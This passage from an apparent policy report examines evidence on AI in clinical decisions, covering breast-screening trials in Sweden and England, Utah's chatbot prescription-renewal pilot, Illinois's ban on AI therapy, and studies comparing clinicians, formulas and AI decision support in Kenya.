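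Hernström and colleagues reply that the extra cancers were mostly of kinds worth finding. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had begun to spread into the surrounding tissue, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not spread beyond where they began. In situ cancers are a common source of overdiagnosis, but the AI and control groups each had three of the lowest-grade ones, and about half of the 23 extra ones were high-grade. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, also says the results suggest "a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis".

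This reply is fairly strong for in situ cancers but weaker for invasive ones. The AI group had 100 grade I invasive cancers, which tend to grow slowly, against 67 in the control group, a larger increase than in any other grade. But it also had more cancers of the aggressive triple-negative type, 16 against 6. The software probably found some dangerous tumours early and some harmless ones unnecessarily. Sánchez points out that none of the MASAI analyses had overdiagnosis or breast cancer deaths as an outcome.

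The next round of screening would be a better test. If AI-supported reading only finds cancers sooner, that round should find fewer cancers in the AI group. If it doesn't, many of the extra cancers were probably overdiagnosed.

### The reader who remains

A radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI and could overrule the software, Transpara, and often did. Transpara gave 655 women its highest scores. Radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9%. This is good evidence that they really reviewed the mammograms, because radiologists who merely approved the software's results would have recalled nearly all of these women, adding several hundred false alarms in the AI group.

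The radiologists' independence is less certain for images with low scores. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists, making them slower to recall women with low scores and more alert when scores were high. This cuts false alarms when the score is right, but if the program gives a visible cancer a low score, it could also lead the only reader to miss the cancer, which would be automation bias.

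Screening with AI may be worse at finding lobular cancer, which can be hard to see on a mammogram. It was the only main type of invasive cancer that radiologists found less often in the AI group, with 31 cases against 40. The difference may be due to chance.

A programme could save more readings by using the software to clear low-risk images without a human reader. Transpara's makers calibrated it to give each score to about a tenth of mammograms, so roughly 70% should fall into the trial's low-risk band of 1 to 7. Leaving these unread would save about another 70,000 readings per 100,000 women. MASAI provides no direct evidence that this would be safe, because a radiologist read all of those images.

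Data from Norway give a rough idea of the risk. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the version of Transpara that MASAI used gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening. If the same share applied in Sweden, about 82 of the 637 cancers found per 100,000 women would have scored 9 or less. A human would still read some of these, because they would have scored 8 or 9, but no one would see the rest. Women are also recalled for symptoms they report, which led to 169 of the 1,110 recalls in MASAI's AI group, so a programme without readers would need another way to act on these.

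Software already works alone in some other kinds of screening. Sánchez describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which a program looked for eye damage without a specialist checking its results. It correctly identified 87.2% of those who had the damage and 90.7% of those who did not. Whether such figures are good enough depends on how soon patients are screened again and how much harm a missed case can do before then.

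### New software and different women

MASAI tested one version of one program on images from one manufacturer's machines. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had read screening mammograms for more than five years. The women were aged 40 to 80, and most were screened every 18 months to two years. The researchers did not record ethnicity.

The program's scores don't seem to carry over exactly from one population to another. Transpara should have given a score of 10 to about 10% of the women, but gave it to only 7.2%. In Sweden this meant fewer second readings than planned and seems to have done no harm. In another country the share scoring 10 could be higher, which would reduce the saving, or the program could give low scores to more of the women with cancer.

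Updates raise a similar problem. MASAI began in April 2021, and by the time its interval-cancer results came out in January 2026, a newer version of Transpara existed. A health service that buys Transpara now may therefore get software that the trial did not test, as happened to Tessa's users.

However, updates to mammogram-reading software are easier to check than updates to a chatbot, because researchers can run a new version on stored images from women whose later health they already know. The Norwegian researchers did this and found that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with version 1.7. For interval cancers the two versions were almost equal, at 44.5% and 45.0%. The update seems to have improved the software, or at least not made it worse. But a test on stored images can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores, so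 it can't replace a trial of the whole procedure.

The results are least useful for the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, as an American radiologist told Diagnostic Imaging (2026). American clinics that used software to reduce the number of readings would usually have to remove the only reader.

### Why this could be tested before anyone cut readers

Radiologists are scarce and expensive, so breast screening faces cost pressure too. That pressure alone doesn't explain why replacing a reader was tested in a trial while Australia's home-care algorithm took effect through a budget decision. Part of the reason is that screening results can be checked. A biopsy shows whether a recalled woman has cancer, and a cancer registry records most of the cancers that readers miss, but no such test exists for the right amount of home care.

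The institutions in the earlier cases could have copied other features of the trial. The Swedish researchers kept a comparison group, which showed what happened without the software. Kaiser could have done the same by randomly sending some callers to a therapist and others to the script, then counting how many in each group needed urgent care within a month. This would have cost little, because Kaiser would have had both kinds of staff for a time.

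The researchers also removed human readers in stages. They went from two readers to one for most images, kept two for the riskiest, and checked the results before the trial ended. If the software had performed badly, a radiologist would still have seen every image, and the programme could have returned to double reading the next day, which an institution that has already dismissed its trained staff cannot do.

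The single reader kept the authority to decide, and the researchers published how often radiologists used it. Australia's health department could not give a comparable figure for its delegates.

### Adoption and England's EDITH trial

Some screening programmes had already introduced AI by February 2025, as Hernström and colleagues noted that month. The trial's final results, which covered interval cancers, came out almost a year later. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports results from Denmark and Germany. After Denmark's programme adopted AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, while radiologists' workload fell by 33.5%. In Germany's PRAIM study of 463,094 women, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, at a similar recall rate.

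These results agree with MASAI's and come from many more women. But neither study was randomised, so differences between the women or the radiologists could explain part of the gain. The results are more useful as evidence that the Swedish finding was not limited to four sites and one program.

England is running its own trial before deciding whether to drop the second reader. EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) began recruiting in Cambridge on 23 November 2026. It is due to include about 660,000 women at some 30 centres and costs £10 million. The government announced the trial in February 2025, when BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that it would start in April, so recruitment began about a year and a half late.

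ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's public registration, sets out three groups. The clinic day on which a woman attends determines her group at random:

- Two people read her mammogram, as now.
- One person reads it, and then AI acts as the second reader.
- AI scores it first, and then one person reads it if the risk is low, or two if it is high.

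If the readers disagree, or the reader and the AI disagree, one or more human experts make the final decision. Comparing the two AI groups may show whether it matters if readers see the AI's score before or after reading the mammogram. A low score may sway a radiologist who sees it first.

The researchers will look for at least one extra cancer per 1,000 women and will accept no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. MASAI would have met both standards, with 1.4 more cancers and 1.5 more recalls per 1,000 women. EDITH should also fill several of MASAI's gaps. Each centre will use one of several AI systems, chosen at random, and the researchers will compare results by ethnicity, breast density and income. They will also measure how long radiologists spend reading, count the cancers found at the next screening, and design a system for monitoring the software should the NHS adopt it nationally.

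The main analysis will cover cancers found and women recalled, before the researchers have counted the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. The full count is unlikely to be ready before late 2032, because NHS England expects recruitment to take three years and women in England have three years between screenings. If the first results are good, the NHS will have to decide whether to keep paying for two readers for about three more years while it waits to learn what one reader and a program have missed.

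## Utah and Illinois: permitting and forbidding care without a clinician

England is running a trial before it decides whether software can replace a second reader of mammograms. Utah has let the New York company Doctronic start using a chatbot to renew patients' prescriptions, and plans to withdraw doctors in stages if the results are good enough. Illinois, by contrast, has a 2025 law that bars AI from providing therapy or making decisions about it.

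In October 2026 a doctor still had to approve every prescription renewal that the software in Utah's programme recommended, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). When Utah announced the programme in January 2026, several news outlets incorrectly reported that AI was already renewing prescriptions without doctors.

### How Doctronic renews a prescription

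The state and the company signed a 12-month agreement in October 2025, with one possible extension of up to 12 more months. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes each step of a renewal.

Suppose a woman in rural Utah has run out of blood-pressure tablets and her prescription has expired. She opens a free Doctronic account, and an outside service checks her identity. She photographs the bottle, and Doctronic's software reads her name, the drug and the dose from the label. The software then looks her up in Surescripts, a national prescription database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over.

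The chatbot asks why she takes the drug, whether it works and whether she has had side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and blood tests, and compares her answers with clinical guidelines. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. If her case is complicated or she asks for a person, one of Doctronic's doctors decides. Otherwise the prescription goes to her pharmacy, labelled as coming from an AI system, and the pharmacist can still refer it to a doctor. After a limited number of renewals, she has to see a clinician.

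The agreement lists 192 drugs. Most are familiar, such as statins, antidepressants, contraceptive pills and vitamin E, but the list also includes steroids and blood thinners. It leaves out injections and controlled substances such as opioids.

Under the agreement, doctors' involvement is meant to shrink in three phases. They check renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. From then on, they check 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% in the second phase, which would be a much weaker safeguard.

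Even if none of the 250 patients in the first phase received a dangerous renewal, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or one in 83 (the upper 95% limit). After 1,250 patients without one, the limit would be about one in 420. That may be good enough for hay-fever tablets but not for blood thinners, which only a few of the 1,250 patients would be taking. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would be a far better test, but the agreement requires only 250 patients in all.

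### What the state waived

Utah law allows only licensed professionals to authorise a prescription renewal. The state's licensing division agreed not to enforce this against Doctronic, and waived some rules for telehealth providers, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. It will not discipline a clinician who serves only as the named prescriber and never deals with the patient. In the last phase, most prescriptions could therefore carry the name of someone who never saw the case. This goes further than nominal review, in which a clinician is at least said to have reviewed the case.

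The agreement does not stop an injured patient from suing. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the software to the same standard as a doctor, according to Becker's Hospital Review. But state officials found that the company's terms of service included a statement that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the statement and not applying the cap to renewals. The health law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet worked out who is responsible for such errors, mostly because nobody has brought them such a case.

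### Why a four-dollar renewal can't include a doctor

Doctronic charges $4 per renewal and says the price may fall. A video visit with one of its doctors costs $39, so a patient who would otherwise need one saves $35. Clinics may save too. Mello points out in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that when patients email their doctor for a renewal, nobody pays for the work.

Doctronic can't keep its price at $4 for long if doctors continue to review every case. If a doctor costs $180 an hour (an invented figure), $4 pays for 80 seconds of review. A five-minute review would cost $15, so the company would lose $11 on each renewal before other expenses. If doctors reviewed only 5% of cases, the average review cost would fall to 75 cents per renewal. Doctronic may be willing to lose money during a pilot, but its business depends on reaching the last phase, and the state will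 decide whether to allow that using data produced by Doctronic's own doctors.

### The evidence before and after launch

Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations. Doctronic's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Both company founders co-wrote the study. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), no independent scientists had reviewed the paper by July.

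The study also tested a different task from renewing prescriptions. Urgent-care patients come with a new complaint, while the danger in a renewal is that a drug the patient has taken for years no longer suits her. It is also odd that the software and the clinician disagreed about the illness in 19% of cases but about treatment in fewer than 1%. Either many of these illnesses call for the same treatment, or the researchers were rather generous in counting plans as matching. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

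The state published the first results in May 2026. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a blood test, for the remaining 9%. They thought 31% of the cases passed to them had not needed a doctor. Out of every 1,000 requests, the software therefore recommended about 65 renewals that doctors would not yet have approved and made about 87 referrals that they considered unnecessary.

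Fierce Healthcare also reports a more favorable figure of 97%, the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two doctors considered appropriate. The second doctor reviewed only cases where the first had asked for more information, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. Second doctors might have questioned some of the approvals if they had checked those too.

All these reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case on the information the chatbot had collected. If the chatbot failed to ask about something, they probably couldn't tell. A better test would have an outside doctor interview a random sample of patients without seeing the chatbot's questions or its recommendation. The state has started an independent review, which could include such a test.

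No one had reported a serious safety incident after about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its software and its doctors as at most a minor-to-moderate risk. An outside test found potential weaknesses when users deliberately tried to manipulate the chatbot, but the state thinks typical users are unlikely to be harmed. Doctors approved every renewal, so the lack of reported incidents is mostly evidence about how safe the software and the doctors are together.

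### Is a renewal also a check-up?

The state's medical licensing board learned of the programme only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend it. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, because doses need adjusting, new drugs may interact with old ones and treatments can stop working. Its chair, family doctor Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months. For example, blood thinners become dangerous for someone who has developed a stomach ulcer.

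The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied that a doctor was reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. It also said the chatbot asks about the same things a doctor would.

A better answer, given in the state's policy memorandum, is that ordinary renewals often aren't check-ups either. In many clinics, a doctor covering for a colleague works through a queue of requests with little time for each. Utah also lets pharmacists give emergency refills of most drugs without asking the prescriber. A chatbot that asks eight sets of questions may check more thoroughly than a covering doctor who asks none.

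But a chatbot can ask only about what the patient knows. Someone taking a diuretic may feel well while her potassium falls, and only a blood test will show it. The memorandum recommended that Doctronic encourage but not require patients to share their medical records, partly because the drug list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That reason is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes metformin and levothyroxine. The same memorandum names kidney tests for metformin and thyroid tests among the main reasons for consulting a full record.

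The memorandum also proposed new rules for some riskier drugs. Before each renewal of certain blood thinners, the chatbot would have to ask about bleeding, recent painkiller use and planned operations, and the patient would have to see a doctor after about 90 days. These rules amount to a concession to the board on those drugs. The state has since removed at least two drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats, and set up a working group with the board.

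Doctors can also use the need for a renewal to bring a patient in. If a doctor prescribes only three months of tablets because she wants to see the patient again, Doctronic may renew them without her knowledge. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the company leaves it to patients to tell her, although it sends the renewal to Surescripts, where she could look it up.

### The harm of running out

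Doctronic's case rests on the harm done when people don't take their medicine, which researchers have linked to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty in getting a prescription. That would be 37,500 deaths a year, but his 30% includes people who can't afford the drug, and an easier renewal won't help them. The 125,000 figure is also based on an association, and people who skip their medicine may differ in other ways from those who take it.

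About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary-care provider, and all but five of the state's counties have at least one area with too few primary-care doctors. A new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment, which is longer than emergency refills from a pharmacist can cover.

Utah can't yet show that the programme closes these gaps. The state says it has no robust evidence of benefits because it put safety first and scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases. To show that the gaps are closing, it would need to know how many users would otherwise have run out. A user who switches from a clinic to the chatbot for convenience saves time but may lose a check-up.

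### From renewals to first prescriptions

On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots. August AI will renew prescriptions, much like Doctronic, and Expect Fitness will plan exercises for women with pelvic floor problems. Nolla Health's app goes further and writes initial prescriptions, for acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that patients scan their face, and the software rates the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. Doctors check the prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and those for the next 400 afterwards.

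The state seems to have learned from the dispute over Doctronic. Nolla met the licensing board before getting approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the app can move to the next phase only if doctors agree with at least 95% of its prescriptions and it never misses a patient who should not have the drug. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would be too low, although most of its drugs are riskier than acne cream.

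Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss. Mello has warned about this kind of expansion, in which approval of one modest use makes the next easier to accept. Expanding step by step is reasonable if each new use has to pass its own test, as Nolla's does. It would be harder to defend if the state accepted a good record with blood-pressure tablets in place of evidence about insulin.

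### Illinois's ban on AI therapy

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act became law on 1 August 2025. It is meant to ensure that qualified, licensed or certified professionals deliver therapy, and to protect people from unqualified providers, "including unregulated artificial intelligence systems" (Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*). It is also meant to respect people's access to community-based and faith-based help.

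The Illinois Act prohibits AI from providing mental health care directly or making therapeutic decisions, according to Open Minds' *Illinois House Bill 1806 Wellness & Oversight For Psychological Resources Act*. Licensed professionals may still use AI for administration and supplementary support. A therapist could presumably use software to book appointments or draft her notes, but not to run a session while she sees someone else. In the Therabot trial, a chatbot treated patients while staff read the conversations. A company that offered the same service to the public would have difficulty staying within these limits.

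Representative Barbara Hernandez, who championed the bill, compared AI therapy to having a stomach problem diagnosed by someone who only pretends to have medical training (Illinois House Democrats (2025)). The comparison fits software that passes itself off as a therapist, but it fits less well when the software is open about what it is and has done well in a trial, because the patient isn't deceived and may get better.

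The ban may not prevent nominal review either, since a therapist who approves 100 software-drafted treatment plans a day might technically comply.

### Chatbots that don't claim to be therapists

A person who is too worried to sleep can tell a general chatbot about it. The company behind the chatbot sells it for writing emails and planning holidays, and doesn't call it a therapist. But the chatbot may respond as a therapy app would, by suggesting a breathing exercise or helping the person question a frightening thought.

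Legislators can define therapy by what a company claims or by what its software does. Regulators can enforce a definition based on claims by reading advertisements, but a company can avoid it by calling its product a wellness companion. A definition based on function could cover any chatbot that comforts a user before an exam. The company would then have to monitor private conversations and cut some of them off, perhaps just as a user had begun to talk about suicide.

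A ban based on claims could also push people towards the less suitable product. A company that tests its therapy app and describes it honestly would have to leave the state, while a general chatbot that nobody has tested as a treatment could stay. Illinois could reduce this problem by requiring general chatbots to direct users in crisis to a person. That requirement would apply whether or not the conversation counted as therapy.

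### When the alternative is no care

Critics of a ban can argue that its supporters compare software with therapists many people can't get, and that a ban does nothing to train more therapists. For someone with no prospect of an appointment, even a mediocre app might be better than nothing.

Whether it is depends on who uses the app. Let g be the average benefit of the software compared with no care, t the average benefit of a therapist, and x the share of users who would otherwise have seen one. Let p be the probability that the software seriously harms a user, and h the size of that harm, in the same units. Allowing the software helps people on average if

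g > x·t + p·h.

In the Therabot trial, depression scores fell by 3.5 points more among users than among people on the waiting list. If a therapist achieves 6 points (an invented figure) and serious harm is too rare to matter, allowing the chatbot does good overall as long as fewer than 58% of its users gave up a therapist for it. But in the London trial of Wysa, the chatbot group did no better than people who were waiting. When g is close to zero, the software doesn't help even people who have no alternative. Supporters of the access argument therefore need to show that the particular product works, as well as that therapists are scarce. Therabot might also achieve less and have a higher p without the staff who supervised it.

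The share x can also change. An insurer that can point to a cheap app may feel less pressure to pay therapists enough to join its network. People who would have found a therapist then no longer can, and the app looks like their only option. A state could allow the software but guard against this by barring insurers from counting it towards their duty to provide enough therapists.

### The two states compared

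| | Utah (Doctronic) | Illinois (therapy) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may decide | A doctor at first, then the software for listed drugs | A licensed professional |
| Who answers for mistakes | Doctronic has insurance, but no court has tested its liability | The professional, as in ordinary therapy |
| What evidence the state demands | The company's own study at first, then agreement with doctors | None, since good results don't lift the ban |
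| What someone without a clinician can do | Renew an existing prescription for $4 | Wait, go without or use a general chatbot |

A state could sensibly let AI renew prescriptions but ban it from providing therapy, because a renewal continues a treatment that a clinician has already chosen, while a therapist makes new choices in every session. But Utah has also allowed AI in mental health. The same programme earlier covered ElizaChat, an app that schools can offer to teenagers, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

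Utah can correct its mistakes if the evidence is reported honestly, because the state can cancel the agreement at any time. Illinois's ban protects people from bad software immediately, but the state gives up the chance to learn from its own patients whether any of the software is good. Illinois could keep the ban and still allow supervised trials in which outside researchers, not the vendor, judge the results.

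About 40 states have passed laws on how far providers may use AI in clinical care, according to Holland & Knight. California's AB 1979 is a law of this kind. Texas and Wyoming can waive rules for AI companies much as Utah does, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services. Many of these licensing bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank whose founder also co-founded the software company Palantir. The Food and Drug Administration has not authorised any AI chatbot, but it has signalled that it will mostly not intervene. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years (Hooper Lundy). Since those waivers would cover only federal rules, Illinois's ban would remain in force.

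## Does a human decision-maker improve the decision?

Illinois's ban on AI therapy assumes that a professional decides better than software, and the doctors' reviews in Utah's pilot assume that a doctor will catch the software's mistakes. Psychologists have tested the first assumption since the 1940s, and most of their results contradict it. Researchers have much less evidence on the second, and most of it comes from test cases, not patients.

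### Clinical and statistical prediction

*Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a 1954 book by the American psychologist Paul Meehl, compared two ways of using facts about a person to predict an outcome, such as whether a patient will recover or a prisoner will reoffend. In clinical prediction, a professional weighs the facts in her head. In statistical prediction, a formula combines them, using weights worked out from past cases. Both methods can use facts from any source. A formula can include a psychiatrist's impression that a patient is withdrawn as easily as the patient's age.

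About 20 studies had compared the two methods by then. In one of them, psychiatric staff and an equation each predicted how patients would respond to shock therapy. The equation did much better, even though many of its inputs were vague impressions of the kind staff formed every day. The staff had noticed useful things about their patients but combined them badly.

In 2000 Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 studies from medicine, psychology and other fields that compared human judgment with statistical prediction. On average the statistical methods were about 10% more accurate. According to Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote in a 1996 preface to his book that the clinician was more accurate in no more than 5% of the studies. In roughly half of the studies neither method had a clear advantage, but a payer would still have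 reason to choose the formula in those cases because it is cheaper.

Formulas do well partly because they always give the same answer for the same file, while a clinician may judge it differently on Monday morning and Friday afternoon. Clinicians also seldom learn what happened to the patients they sent home, so they can't correct the weight they give to each fact.

Clinicians have long replied that every patient is unique. Meehl's book quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who thought it a fallacy to reason that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, then this delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending. Something about this delinquent may indeed set him apart, but a clinician who wants to beat the formula has to know which delinquents are the exceptions. If she predicts that all of them will reoffend, she is right 80% of the time. If she picks 20% as exceptions no better than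 chance, she is right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

The formulas that beat clinicians in this research had weights based on recorded outcomes, and researchers then tested their predictions against what happened. The research doesn't show that every formula would do as well. Kaiser's triage script and Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses are rules that people wrote, and nobody has published such a test of Australia's home-care algorithm.

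### The broken leg and the right to override

Meehl also described a case in which anyone should ignore the formula. Suppose a formula predicts with 90% confidence that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday night, but someone then learns that he broke his leg that morning. The broken leg rules out the trip, but the formula does not account for it because too few people in the data had one.

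A broken leg is an unusually good reason to override a formula because it is easy to confirm and obviously keeps a man at home. Most of the reasons that tempt clinicians to override are weaker. A clinician may feel that a patient is more determined than his scores indicate, or that his family will cope. These impressions are sometimes right, but a clinician who gives each one as much weight as a broken leg will override the formula too often.

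Suppose a formula is right in 85% of 1,000 cases, each with two possible answers. A clinician who overrides the formula corrects an error if its answer was wrong and creates one if it was right. Suppose she starts with the cases that seem clearest to her.

| Cases overridden | Errors corrected | Errors created | Cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 850 |
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 866 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 850 |
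| 200 | 70 | 130 | 790 |

She breaks even when her overrides create as many errors as they correct, so half of them must be right. Because only 15% of the formula's answers are wrong, she has to be more than three times as good as chance at picking them out. She does best by stopping well before 100 overrides. The 80 overrides after the first 20 correct 32 errors and create 48, which cancels the gain from the first 20.

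The more accurate a formula is, the harder it is for a clinician to improve on it by reviewing its decisions. If the formula is right in 850 of 1,000 cases and she notices 60% of its errors, she corrects 90 of the 150. She then lowers overall accuracy if she overturns more than 90 of the 850 right answers, or about 11%. If the formula is right in 95% of cases, the same skill corrects only 30 errors, and she lowers accuracy if she overturns more than about 3% of the right answers.

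Accuracy is not always the right measure, however. In triage, missing a suicidal caller does far more harm than giving a caller an unneeded urgent appointment. Suppose it does 20 times as much (also an invented figure), and a nurse overrides the formula 100 times, always towards more urgent care. If 40 of those callers needed it and 60 did not, the service makes 20 more errors than the formula alone would, but she has prevented as much harm as 800 unneeded appointments would do, while adding only 60. An institution that counted only how often she was right would wrongly take the override away from her.

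### Combining people and AI on test cases

Most of this older research compared the clinician with the formula, but hospitals more often give the clinician a program's answer and let her decide. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how the person alone, the AI alone and the two together performed.

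On average, combinations of people and AI did much better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but somewhat worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. In more than 95% of the combined systems, the person made the final decision.

Results varied widely around this average, depending on the task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Across the experiments, the combination outperformed either alone where people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also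 know when to distrust the AI. This fits the override example, in which the result depends on choosing the right cases to override.

This is awkward for institutions that promise a human in the loop, because they are most likely to buy software for tasks on which it beats their staff, and on those tasks giving a person the final say tends to lower accuracy. But only some of the participants in the experiments were doctors. Others were students or people doing small online jobs for pay, and some tasks, such as judging hotel reviews, have little in common with assessing a patient. The comparison is also strict, because it sets the person and software together against whichever did better alone in each experiment, and that result will sometimes have been due to luck.

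Early trials of doctors given access to language models showed a similar pattern. In 2024 Goh and colleagues reported a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored higher than either group, so the doctors who had it made little use of its diagnostic ability.

Those models are now old. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) tested much newer ones, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, alongside eight physicians on 150 simulated consultations in Polish. The physicians and the models worked separately, so the study compares them as diagnosticians but can't show whether a physician would have improved a model's answer. The paper recommends trials in ordinary clinics that measure patient outcomes.

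### Real patients in Kenya

The best evidence from real care comes from Penda Health, a company that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has completed three years of training and a supervised internship and works without a doctor. Penda added AI Consult to its electronic records. The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinical officer's notes as she types and shows a green, yellow or red signal. She must open and acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but she can ignore its advice.

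*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI tool. Independent doctors who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. This meant one fewer visit with a diagnostic error in every 18. When Penda Health, which ran the clinics, phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the group without it said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

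A randomised trial followed, with an outside research institute and an independent panel of Kenyan family doctors. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms, an emergency or a missed diagnosis.

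Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because patients were spread unevenly, with one clinic supplying 1,088 of the AI group's patients and only 401 of the control group's. The plausible effects range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

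The notes again contained better diagnoses and treatment plans. One possible reason patients did not measurably benefit is that most people who visit a clinic with a cough or a fever recover regardless of how good the notes are. Another is that the trial was too small, since the researchers had planned it to detect a halving of failures. Detecting a modest change in hospital admissions and deaths would require more than 100,000 patients.

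The researchers also had the panel review 1,000 red alerts. The panel judged the advice definitely or mostly sound in 918 of them and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The clinical officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel thought 716 of these responses were unjustified. Always following the advice would apparently have been better than leaving the decision to the clinicians. But the panel worked from records, and some clinicians may have had good reasons they didn't enter, such as a patient who couldn't pay for another test.

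The Penda trial can't show whether a human improves the software's decision, because a clinical officer decided in both groups. MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, had no group without a radiologist either. Such trials measure what software adds to a clinician's work. Measuring the clinician's contribution would require a third group of patients for whom the software decided alone, and few ethics committees would approve that without strong evidence from safer tests.

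The tool also did not save clinicians time, as the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. The software cost about four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, so Penda may save a little money overall. But a tool like this cuts an institution's wage bill only if the institution then employs fewer or lower-paid people.

### Automation bias

A clinician with the final say can misuse software in two opposite ways. She can ignore good advice, as Penda's clinicians often did, or she can show automation bias, either by accepting bad advice against her own evidence or by stopping her own search because the program has flagged nothing. Time pressure encourages both forms of automation bias, and so does blame, if she expects more trouble for a mistake made against the software's advice than for one made by following it.

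An earlier version of Penda's tool, which gave advice only when clinicians pressed a button, provides some evidence of both problems. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had doctors review 1,469 consultations from 2024 in which clinicians had requested advice. The clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice in 62% of cases. Yet they seemed to adopt 67 (58%) of the 115 pieces of advice that the reviewers considered harmful, 25 of them fully and 42 partly.

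Clinicians acted on harmful advice more often than on advice in general, which is troubling. Some of the advice should have been easy to reject. The model misread "FGC" in the notes as female genital circumcision, when the clinician meant "fair general condition". It also flagged an oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal, though this is normal at Nairobi's altitude. But the reviewers did not report that clinicians had acted on those mistakes, and they had to infer clinicians' reasons from the notes. The most common harmful advice was to prescribe an unsuitable medicine, which the clinician might have done without it.

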